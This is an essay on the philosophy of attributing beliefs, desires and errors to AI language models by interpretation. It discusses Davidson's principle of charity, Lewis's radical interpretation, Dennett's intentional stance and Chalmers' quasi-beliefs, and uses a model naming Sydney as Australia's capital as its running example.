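# Attributing Beliefs, Perceptions and Desires to AI Systems by Interpretation

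## What it means to attribute a belief by interpretation

To attribute a belief by interpretation is to conclude that a creature believes something because the belief makes sense of what the creature says and does. People constantly do this with each other and with their dogs. In the 1970s, several philosophers, including Donald Davidson and David Lewis, asked what they could learn from this practice about the nature of belief. Others now apply it to artificial systems, mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

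Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A person who sincerely gave that answer would have a false belief. The model may have the same false belief, or it may have no belief about Australia at all, in which case the sentence is false but the model is not mistaken. Choosing between these descriptions requires a view of what a belief is and what behaviour can show about it.

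### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in the larger models, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The input is a text called the *context*, which includes the user's question, anything earlier in the conversation, and usually some instructions from the developer. The model uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It then picks one token, usually at random and roughly in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again. This random choice is called *sampling*, and it means that a model asked for the capital of Australia can answer "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.1 when the model picks the city's name, about one answer in ten would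 be wrong without any change in the weights.

Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of mostly human text. In *post-training*, they adjust the weights further, using example conversations and rewards for good answers, so that the model responds as a helpful assistant would. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes models that have only been pretrained as prone to drift between voices and personalities, whereas current assistants keep a fairly steady character.

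This description doesn't mention belief, and some critics infer that the model has no beliefs because it "just" predicts tokens. Shevlin replies that almost any system that processes information can be correctly described at several levels. A description of a human being in terms of nerve cells doesn't mention belief either. I think the reply works, but it only answers an objection to attributing beliefs. The fact that the model predicts tokens doesn't settle the Sydney case either way.

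### Beliefs and other attitudes

A belief is a *propositional attitude*, a state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Someone can take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing that it is raining, wanting it to rain, or supposing for the sake of argument that it is raining. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why both the proposition and the attitude matter for AI. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. And if a system represents that a war has broken out, it matters greatly whether it believes this or has it as a goal.

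A *credence* is a degree of belief. Someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. A token probability is not automatically a credence. The 0.1 in the example above is the probability that the text continues with "Sydney", which doesn't settle whether the model is 10% confident that Sydney is the capital. After the opening of a story about a schoolboy who gets every capital wrong, "Sydney" might have a probability of 0.9, but that wouldn't suggest the model had become more confident that Sydney is Australia's capital.

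Chalmers also separates *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, which persist when inactive. For example, people still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. On this account, a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes, and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text) would encode occurrent ones.

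*Intentional state* is a wider term for any state that is about something, including seeing and hearing as well as believing and wanting. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". In an example from DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, you notice a friend admiring the cherry blossoms in Central Park and conclude that the friend sees a tree.

*Interpretivism* (also called "interpretationism") is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that is well explained by attributing them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, but apples don't, because supposing that an apple wants something doesn't make its behaviour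 any easier to understand. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models also meet it, at least when they use a new name to refer to something, because beliefs and intentions explain that behaviour more easily than implementation details do.

### Radical interpretation

*Radical interpretation* is Davidson's name for working out what a subject believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of the three. This is difficult because, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to find out what the speaker's sentences mean, and needs to know what the sentences mean to find out what the speaker believes. For example, a stranger who says "the capital is Sydney" may have a false belief about Australia's seat of government, or may have a true belief and use "capital" to mean "largest city".

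Davidson's solution starts with the sentences that the speaker holds true, since an interpreter can often tell that someone accepts a sentence before knowing what it means. To work out the meaning, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent and largely right (the *principle of charity*). In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson adds desire to belief and meaning, and holds that none of the three can be analysed in terms of the others. An interpreter has to work out all three together, with behaviour as the only evidence.

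Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more information. He supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: every particle, every movement, his whole history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From these facts we are to "solve for the rest", which consists of Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same attitudes as he would express them, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis treats Davidson's problem as one part of this larger one.

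Six principles constrain the solution:

- Charity: Karl should come out as believing and wanting what he ought to, by our lights, with allowance for the evidence and training he has had.
- Rationalization: his attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would make this exact with decision theory, so that Karl's actual behaviour has the highest expected utility of the options open to him.
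- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to should be party to a convention of uttering sentences only when they are true.
- Generativity: the meanings should follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: unless Karl has some reason to deceive, the sentences he could be brought to utter should normally express things he firmly believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

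Under Manifestation, the fact that the model can be brought to output the sentence about Sydney counts in favour of attributing the false belief. Rationalization also requires the belief to fit the model's other behaviour. If the model can book travel and someone asks it to arrange a visit to the Australian parliament, we would expect a model with this belief to book a flight to Sydney. Lewis complained that Davidson's method relies too heavily on language and neglects belief as it shows in other behaviour. His preferred method treats speech, at the first step, as just more behaviour to explain. This is awkward for a model that only converses, because nearly everything it does is speech. An agent that acts through other software gives an interpreter more kinds of behaviour to use as evidence.

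Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He was not offering a practical procedure, and he set aside as irrelevant the obstacles a real investigator would face. Finding out is a more realistic aim with AI systems because, as Chalmers points out, we can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm a system runs. He proposes a *computational* version of the problem, which is to solve for a system's attitudes given its network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its surroundings. Davidson's interpreter could not use most of this information.

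There may be no single correct interpretation of a system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, one lesson of the tradition from W. V. Quine to Davidson is that no way of assigning meanings and beliefs is ever uniquely correct. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, for instance when no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises are equally good. But he refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

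### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretivism is simpler to apply. He calls it the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. DeVita reproduces a passage that describes the procedure for a chess computer.

1. Decide to treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. It ought to believe that the pieces stand where they do, and that its queen is under attack.
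3. Work out in the same way what it ought to want. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep the queen.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those goals if those beliefs are true. It will move the queen, protect her, or find something better to do, such as giving checkmate.

A decent chess player can make the prediction in seconds without knowing anything about the program. Dennett did not claim that this always works. Sometimes the reasoning doesn't settle what a rational agent would do, as when three quiet moves look equally good.

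Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report in *AI Wellbeing* that, for Dennett, attributing beliefs to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this requirement because, although we can say it "believes" the room is warm, the expansion of mercury explains its behaviour just as well. But tracing a strong chess program's computation move by move is a hopeless way to follow the game. Dennett also denied that beliefs are merely useful fictions. As Shevlin explains, he held that the intentional stance succeeds because it picks out "real patterns" in the world, which someone who refused to use it would miss.

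### Evidence for a belief, or what the belief consists in

The claim that interpretation grounds the attribution of a belief can mean that successful interpretation is *evidence* for a belief that exists independently of the interpretation, or that being interpretable in the right way is *what having the belief consists in*. Much of the argument about AI depends on which one a writer means.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks that the success of the intentional stance is evidence of agency but is not what agency consists in. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive, though the ability to drive does not consist in holding one. Similarly, the success of physics in explaining motion by gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Dennett makes the stronger claim, quoted by List, that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the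 intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

Lewis also takes the constitutive view. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, holds that to believe something is to be such that the best scheme of interpretation for one's *kind* assigns one that belief. He compares a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number stored in register 17. If a factory defect in one calculator keeps that state from doing its usual job, we would still say that the machine has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because that is what the state is in calculators of that model. On this view, a single odd answer about Sydney does little to determine what a system believes, because the best scheme is the one that does best over many occasions, including ones that never arise.

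On the constitutive reading, an AI system has a belief if attributing that belief makes sense of the system's behaviour and predicts more of it over a wide range of cases. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is worded, places the parliament there and sends diplomats there, then it believes that Sydney is the capital, and no discovery about its internal workings could show otherwise.

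On the evidential reading, the same behaviour is evidence for the belief, but another explanation could defeat that evidence. Shevlin raises such an explanation for what models output about their own minds. Human writing is full of talk about thoughts and feelings, so a network trained on it would produce "I believe" and "I feel" whether or not it believed or felt anything, which makes such sentences weak evidence. List takes an opposing argument from Levinstein and Herrmann. Accurate beliefs about the world might be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce them even though developers reward only the prediction. It is an empirical question which explanation is right, and facts about a model's internal states bear on it. Goldstein and Levinstein, who consider whether belief-desire psychology fits language models, therefore look for internal representations as well as stable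 dispositions to act.

### Rival accounts of belief

According to *representationalism*, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some version of this view. They use Jerry Fodor's conditions for a psychology of beliefs and desires, on which the theory must posit states that can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that certain language agents, programs that wrap a language model in a system of memory and planning, easily meet these conditions because they keep their observations and goals as English sentences in a file and act on them. One might object that the file gets its meaning from people who read English,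 as a diary does. The argument also does not carry over to a bare model that answers "Sydney", which has no such file, so a representationalist has to look for the state among its weights and activations. Stricter versions of the view add further conditions. Fodor himself required thoughts to have parts that recombine freely, and Shevlin describes an account on which evidence against a belief must put the believer into an unpleasant state, a condition that language models are unlikely to meet.

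*Dispositionalism* identifies a belief with a set of tendencies. The *narrow* form includes only tendencies to act and to move into other mental states. On Robert Stalnaker's standard formulation, someone believes a proposition, roughly, if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if that proposition and their other beliefs were true. This is so close to interpretivism that the two usually have the same implications for machines, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that both allow language agents to have beliefs. The *wide* form, which Eric Schwitzgebel defends, adds tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on learning that Australia's capital is Canberra. On his view, a system that had all the behaviour but no experience would be a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer to leave experience out, arguing that if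 intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If that is right, the model has not stated that Sydney is the capital, and its output cannot express that belief. An interpretivist will reply that if intentions best explain the output, the model has them. The argument about meaning therefore cannot settle whether models have attitudes, because it depends on the disputed claim that they lack these intentions.

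### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a term that can be used while this remains unresolved. A system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if its behaviour is interpretable, under a suitable scheme, as that of a system that believes it. The definition has the same wording as the interpretivist's definition of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He can then describe language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires without having to convince the many philosophers who reject interpretivism.

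Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Congdon thinks this makes them too easy to have. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not seem to be one of degree. Congdon concludes that someone will eventually have to find out whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief.

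DeVita (May 2026) objects to both interpretivism and the compromise. He argues that interpretivism attributes far too much. It implies that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, knows how to play chess, when it may only be processing data about positions, and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the floor. Words such as "know" and "want" suggest human psychology, he argues, and readers will take them literally. The quasi-states avoid this problem, but DeVita thinks they are psychological "in name only", and that an interpreter content with them could miss whatever rich and unfamiliar states an AI system really has.

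The charge of over-attribution seems to me weaker than it looks. Deep Blue's data crunching does not show that it lacks knowledge of chess, just as the firing of a grandmaster's nerve cells does not show that the grandmaster lacks it. An interpretivist can accept that Deep Blue knows something about chess and nothing about anything else. The charge of hollowness is partly right, because a quasi-belief explains behaviour only by fitting it into a pattern and does not explain what produces the pattern. But DeVita's own replacement, a neutral "B-state", is not obviously better. In a B-state, a query draws on a store of information and yields an output with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1, so a weather database that returns "rain, 0.7" would seem to qualify.

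Having a quasi-belief requires little of a system, but it requires more than producing one sentence. The interpretation has to predict further behaviour in a wide range of cases. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital once in ten runs, but otherwise answers and plans as though the capital were Canberra, it does not even quasi-believe that the capital is Sydney.

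## Why error can be attributed only against shared beliefs

Davidson argued that an interpreter can tell a false belief from an unusual use of a word only by assuming the speaker shares most of the interpreter's beliefs about obvious matters. This *shared-belief requirement* is part of the principle of charity. Davidson supports it with an argument about the interpreter's evidence and a stronger claim about what gives a belief its content.

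### The yawl and the ketch

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that you and a friend see a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but the smaller mast stands behind the rudder post on a yawl and in front of it on a ketch.

If your friend calls a boat a yawl and you disagree, he may have misjudged the position of the mast and so have a false belief about the boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. People reinterpret each other like this all the time. *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* (Bennett, 1985) gives the example of someone who calls a schemer "a conniving swine". A listener who knows that "connive" originally meant to ignore wrongdoing will still take the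 speaker to mean that the man is manipulative.

However you interpret the remark about the yawl, you assume that your friend sees a boat, that it is the boat you see, and that he believes it has masts. Without these assumptions, you would have no reason to connect his remark with the boat, let alone to think he is mistaken about a mast.

### The argument from evidence

Davidson's argument concerns radical interpretation.

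1. The evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.
2. Whether someone holds a sentence true depends both on what the sentence means to them and on what they believe. Davidson calls holding true "the vector of two forces".
3. The evidence by itself therefore fixes neither the meaning nor the belief, and the interpreter cannot work out either one first.
4. So the interpreter has to assume something about the beliefs, namely that the speaker agrees with the interpreter on plain matters, such as whether it is raining.
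5. The interpreter then gives each sentence about such matters the truth condition that obtains, in the interpreter's own opinion, when the speaker holds the sentence true.
6. Words from these sentences turn up in others. Once the interpreter knows what the words mean, some of the sentences that the speaker holds true will come out false, and the interpreter can call the speaker mistaken.

An example from Quine makes it easier to see where charity enters. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" when rabbits run past. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives, Davidson's interpreter first confirms a generalisation about what speakers accept:

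(H) A speaker holds "Gavagai!" true at a time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time.

The interpreter treats this as support for a claim about truth:

(T) "Gavagai!" is true when a speaker says it at a time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time.

The step from (H) to (T) is reasonable only if the speakers are usually right about rabbits. Suppose a speaker accepts "Gavagai!" on twenty occasions, nineteen times when a rabbit is in view and once when a cat is moving through long grass. The interpreter can call the cat case an error, because the other nineteen are good evidence that the word is about rabbits. But if the speaker accepts it for ten rabbits and ten cats, all in plain view, the interpreter should conclude that the word covers both animals and that the speaker made no errors. An interpreter therefore has weaker grounds for calling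 cases errors as the number of errors attributed grows.

In the passage Bennett quotes from "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson says the interpreter should settle logical form first, then deal with sentences containing *indexicals* (words such as "this" and "now", whose reference depends on the occasion), and leave the remaining sentences until last. The assumption of agreement is most useful for the indexical sentences, because speakers accept them at some times and reject them at others. Nobody can learn what "2 + 2 = 4" means by noting when people accept it, because they always accept it.

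In the same essay, Davidson adds that the "problem of interpretation is domestic as well as foreign," a line Ellis quotes in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*. Even two English speakers need some justification for assuming that they mean the same thing by the same words. This is easy to forget with a language model, because its output is in ordinary English.

### Why a belief needs other beliefs

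The argument so far concerns only what an interpreter can find out, so a speaker could still be wrong about nearly everything without any interpreter being able to discover it. Davidson rules this out with *holism* about belief, the view that a belief has its content only through its place among other beliefs.

In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig illustrates holism with the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would not attribute this belief to someone unless we also took her to believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, and that desks are solid. She could be wrong about one of these. But if she thought that guns grew on trees, were good to eat and had never hurt anyone, it would make more sense to conclude that she was thinking about some kind of fruit.

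Davidson makes the same point in "Thought and Talk" (1975) about ancient people who are supposed to have believed that the earth was flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star. Davidson asks whether we can be certain that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth. He concludes that a person needs endless true beliefs about a subject before they can have any belief about it, true or false. On this view, someone with too many false beliefs about the earth has no beliefs about it, and so cannot be wrong about it.

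The flat-earth example doesn't seem to me to prove that much. Someone who had never heard of the solar system could still walk on the earth, dig in it, and watch the sun go down behind it. The beliefs this takes are simple, but they are plausibly enough to make that person's error an error about the earth.

Ludwig points out another limit. Many of the beliefs needed to have a concept are general truths that nobody learns by observation. To have the concept of red, for instance, one must believe that red is a colour and that a surface seen from one position cannot be two colours at the same time. Someone whom Descartes's demon deceived about everything around them could believe all this and still be wrong about the colour of every object. So holism is a good reason to expect agreement about what red is, but a weaker one to expect agreement about which things are red.

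Davidson has to allow that people can hold different beliefs and still mean the same things by their words, because if every difference in belief changed what their words meant, an interpreter would never find a mistake. Holism can seem to rule this out. If the meaning of "elephant" depends on everything a person believes about elephants, then someone who thinks all elephants are grey and someone who thinks some are brown apparently mean different things by the word, and they don't really disagree. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, replies that different sets of beliefs can determine the same meaning, much as 3 and −3 have the same square. The two people's beliefs differ, but taking "elephant" to refer to the same animals makes as many of each person's beliefs true as possible.

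### From Wilson's names to Davidson's charity

The principle of charity began as a rule about names. N. L. Wilson proposed in 1959 that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. In Jackman's illustration, someone makes five statements about "Peter". Four are true if Peter is one man and two are true if he is another, so the speaker is probably talking about the first man.

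Quine turned this into advice for translators in *Word and Object* (1960). He told them to suspect any translation that makes someone say something startlingly false, because bad translation is more likely than extreme silliness. In *Philosophy of Logic*, ten years later, he applied similar reasoning to logical words. If speakers accept a compound sentence but don't accept one of its parts, translators have a reason not to translate the connecting word as "and". His maxim was "Save the obvious". Jackman objects that the maxim gives little guidance on words that occur in less obvious beliefs, whereas Wilson's rule can take account of everything the speaker believes.

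Davidson applied charity to a speaker's beliefs in general and made it a condition of understanding anyone. He sometimes wrote of maximising agreement between speaker and interpreter, but by 1974 he was recommending interpretations that *optimise* it, allowing for errors the interpreter can explain. "Optimise" is the better word because more agreement can make an interpretation worse. If your friend had his back to the sea when a ketch went by, for example, interpreting him as knowing about the boat would increase agreement but would be a worse interpretation.

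An interpreter also can't count agreements. Jackman observes that someone who believes John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on indefinitely. Jackman proposes weighting a speaker's commitments by how *entrenched* they are. One commitment is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them is false. Suppose someone feels drips from an air conditioner and says "It's raining." An interpreter could make this true by counting the drips as rain. But then the speaker's more entrenched belief that rain doesn't come from air conditioners would be false, so a charitable interpreter treats the statement as mistaken.

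### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson later divided charity into two principles. Under the *principle of coherence*, the interpreter must find the speaker largely consistent and reasonable. Under the *principle of correspondence*, the interpreter must take the speaker's beliefs about their surroundings to be largely true. Jackman criticizes Davidson's earlier work for not distinguishing the two. The requirement of shared beliefs comes mostly from correspondence, although shared logic and general beliefs belong to coherence.

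Ludwig thinks coherence follows from what it is to be an agent. We explain why a driver stepped on the brake by saying he wanted to stop the car and thought the brake would stop it. If his beliefs and desires had no sensible connection with his actions, attributing them would explain nothing.

Some psychologists have objected that people are often irrational. In one experiment, subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. The right cards are E and 4, because an even number behind the E or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that the experimenters can identify this mistake only because they already take the subjects to be responding reasonably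 to the task. The subjects may also have understood the rule to imply that every odd number has a vowel behind it, in which case turning over the 5 makes sense.

Outright contradictions are harder to attribute. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) allows that someone can believe each of two contradictory propositions if the two beliefs are kept apart in different parts of the mind, but he does not allow that anyone simply accepts the contradiction.

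Another objection, more relevant to AI, comes from Stephen Stich, who followed Christopher Cherniak in imagining people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that such people could have our concepts, since someone who cannot recognise the simplest inferences that a concept supports does not have the concept. For example, someone who never inferred "It is wet" from "It is cold and wet" would not mean by "and" what we mean. On this view, a system could still have our concepts if it were far better than people at difficult inferences and erratic at moderately easy ones, as long as it could make the simplest.

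Correspondence is much harder to defend. Ludwig finds three versions of it in Davidson's work:

- Other speakers largely agree with the interpreter.
- The sentences that a speaker holds true are largely true.
- A speaker's beliefs, particularly those that respond to their surroundings, are largely true.

He argues that only the version about surroundings gives an interpreter a way to begin. If someone's beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true, then a belief they regularly form when rabbits appear is probably about rabbits.

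Davidson justifies this assumption by arguing that radical interpretation would be impossible without it, and that radical interpretation must be possible because language is by nature a public means of communication. Ludwig compares this with arguing that nature must be uniform because our predictions would otherwise be unjustified, which takes for granted that they are justified. To avoid the same circularity, Davidson must first show that any possible speaker could correctly interpret any other from public evidence. The public nature of language seems to support the weaker claim that we could interpret a speaker who already had similar beliefs about the environment and whose language could express much the same things as ours.

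I think this is a gap in the argument. Ludwig adds that we can still interpret other people without filling it, because we know that they belong to our species, have bodies like ours and live in similar places. That is good evidence about what they are likely to be thinking, but we don't have it for a language model.

### What the requirement leaves open

No particular belief has to be shared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can always withdraw a belief attributed on grounds of charity, but cannot give up charity itself. Your friend could be wrong that the boat is a yawl, that it is moving, or even, if someone has put up a painted screen, that it is a boat. But you couldn't understand him if he were wrong about everything.

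The shared beliefs can include ones nobody has put into words, such as Jackman's example that your bed will not turn to oatmeal while you sleep. They can also be false, since interpreters judge truth by their own beliefs. If you and your friend both mistake a ketch for a yawl, you will still understand him when he calls it a yawl.

Davidson wrote in 1974 that "charity is forced on us," because interpretation is impossible without it. He later called the word "charity" a misnomer, since the principle has nothing to do with being nice to people. An interpreter who follows it may well conclude that someone is foolish or badly informed.

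### Attributing the mistakes we would have made

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that charity can lead to the wrong interpretation. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. A philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who only maximised true beliefs would take Paul to be right about the man in the garden, when he is obviously talking about the man in front of him and is wrong.

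Grandy's alternative is the *principle of humanity*, under which the interpreter makes the relations between a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. In practice, this means attributing the mistakes we would have made in the person's place. Davidson's allowance for explicable error gives the same result for Paul, so Grandy's principle is best read as a guide to which errors an interpreter should expect. Jackman instead replies that imagining ourselves in the place of a hiker who suddenly meets a bear may tell us what he believes, but not what "bear" means in his language, which is the question Wilson's principle answers. This reply defends Wilson better than it defends Davidson, who used charity to determine both beliefs and meanings.

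The principle of humanity is harder to apply to a language model, because it isn't obvious what being in the model's place would involve. An interpreter could try to imagine what a person would say about Australia after reading everything the model trained on and seeing nothing else. But no person has learned about the world that way, so the interpreter's guess would be unreliable.

Timothy Williamson proposes that an interpreter should maximise knowledge instead of true belief. Suppose you see a stranger on a train and guess from his face that he is a widowed cellist from Leeds. You are wrong, but your guess happens to fit a man in another town whom you have never met or heard of. Interpreting you as thinking about that man would give you more true beliefs but no more knowledge, because you have no way of knowing anything about him. Jackman also rejects this interpretation, but he keeps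 truth as the interpreter's aim. He argues that we are all deeply committed to the idea that perception, memory and testimony connect us causally with what we think about, and that interpreting you as thinking about the other man would violate this commitment. If Williamson is right, however, true answers that a system gives by luck do not belong in the shared background, no matter how many there are.

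### Could a believer be wrong about nearly everything?

McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that attributing beliefs requires any charity, whether they are *relational* beliefs, which are about a particular thing, or *notional* beliefs, which an interpreter identifies by the concepts involved.

His view is easier to accept for relational beliefs. Someone who thinks that the stars are small holes in a dark dome is wrong about what they are, how big they are and how far away they are, but his beliefs are still about the stars because he sees them. Davidson could answer that this person also believes, correctly, that the stars are bright, numerous and overhead. The example suggests that the shared beliefs can be quite superficial, but not that they are unnecessary.

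For notional beliefs, McGinn argues that if charity were essential to interpretation, the traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he considers absurd. Davidson readily accepts that they would not arise. He thinks general sceptical claims are unintelligible, partly because he holds that thought itself requires a concept of error and of objective truth. This leaves the dispute unresolved.

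Jackman avoids McGinn's objection by distinguishing *the most* true beliefs from *mostly* true beliefs. Suppose someone has fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", of which seven are true of one man and at most six are true of anyone else. Under Wilson's rule, "Aristotle" refers to the first man, although eight of the fifteen beliefs are then false. The rule therefore allows widespread error, but it doesn't guarantee the background of agreement that Davidson wanted.

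McGinn prefers to attribute perceptual experiences first, and beliefs and meanings afterwards. This works well in the yawl example, where you know that your friend has a clear view of the boat. But it gives an interpreter much less to start from when the subject is a model that takes in only text.

Ellis traces this dispute to Davidson's assumption that a condition on *interpreting* a belief is also a condition on *having* one. Davidson studies belief by asking what an interpreter would have to do, but the two conditions need not be the same. Ellis argues that Davidson never adequately defends the assumption, and that what little support he offers already depends on it. If Ellis is right, the argument from evidence limits when an interpreter is entitled to say that a subject is mistaken, but not how mistaken the subject can be. This is still useful to anyone studying an AI system, who has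 to justify particular claims about its errors.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

Davidson compares the *indeterminacy* of interpretation, the lack of a single correct interpretation, to measuring temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The two scales assign different numbers to the same temperature, but neither is wrong, because the formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts one to the other.

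| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 86 |

In both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the temperature rise from Monday to Tuesday equals the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday, so that equality is a fact about the weather. Tuesday's number is double Monday's in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so the doubling is only a feature of the scale. Similarly, Davidson holds that the facts about what someone means are whatever stays the same across all equally good interpretations.

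On one interpretation, your friend means yawl by "yawl" and is mistaken, but on another he means ketch and is right. Further evidence will usually decide between them, such as his answer when you show him a diagram and ask which boat is the yawl. But Davidson admits that nothing can force us to locate a difference in someone's beliefs instead of in their concepts. If two complete interpretations fit equally well and your friend was mistaken on only one of them, his mistake would depend on the choice of interpretation, just as a doubling in temperature depends on the choice of Celsius. An interpreter should therefore attribute an error only if it appears in every interpretation that fits equally well. Davidson doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from his comparison.

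Philosophers disagree about how far indeterminacy goes. Curry (2020) reports in *Interpretivism and norms* that Dennett thought two equally predictive interpretations could disagree on crucial cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Davidson thought there was always a correct answer to whether someone has a certain attitude, just as there is to whether it is below freezing.

Curry goes further than Dennett. He imagines a churchgoer who attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing." Her priest thinks she believes in the resurrection, because he regards thoughtful participation in church life as the surest sign of belief. Her deacon takes her doubts at face value and thinks she doesn't. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Curry concludes that she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's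 model of belief but not relative to the deacon's, and that no norm built into interpretation makes either of them wrong. He cites research on cultural differences in how people learn to attribute mental states as evidence that models of belief vary.

If Curry is right, Davidson's principle is not the single standard for attributing beliefs. Ludwig and Jackman would resist that conclusion. Ludwig bases coherence on what it is to be an agent, and Jackman bases charity on what determines the meanings of words, so neither thinks that the variety of people's actual practices settles the matter. Curry's example also does not show that a shared background is unnecessary. He says that the priest and the deacon would agree about the vast majority of what she believes, and without that agreement they could hardly have such a precise dispute about Easter. Someone who attributes beliefs to an AI system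 should still learn from Curry to say which behaviour they count as believing something, because they have much less settled practice to rely on for these systems.

### Applying the requirement to a non-human subject

With another person, an interpreter can take thousands of shared beliefs for granted. With an AI system, the interpreter has to test for the ones that matter. The following version of the requirement keeps what survives the objections and doesn't depend on Davidson's claim that most of any believer's beliefs must be true. An interpreter may attribute a particular mistaken belief to a system if:

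1. the system's behaviour fits a body of other beliefs about the same things, which the interpreter shares and can list;
2. the system draws the simplest inferences involving the concepts in the mistaken belief;
3. no interpretation on which the system means something else, and is right, explains its wider behaviour equally well; and
4. something about the system's evidence, training or situation could explain why it would be wrong on this point.

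Suppose again that a language model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. To meet condition 1, it should get related matters right, for example that Australia is a country, that Sydney and Canberra are cities there, and that a national government normally sits in the capital. To meet condition 2, it should infer that Canberra is not the capital, since Australia has only one.

Condition 3 raises the yawl problem again, because the model might use "capital" to mean "largest city". The interpreter can check by asking about countries whose capital is not their largest city. If the model names Washington, Ottawa and Ankara, it does not use the word that way, and its answer about Sydney still looks like a mistake. If it names New York, Toronto and Istanbul, the better interpretation is that it means "largest city" and is right about all four countries. For condition 4, the training text might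 often mention Sydney where a reader would expect the capital, or an earlier message in the conversation might contain the wrong answer.

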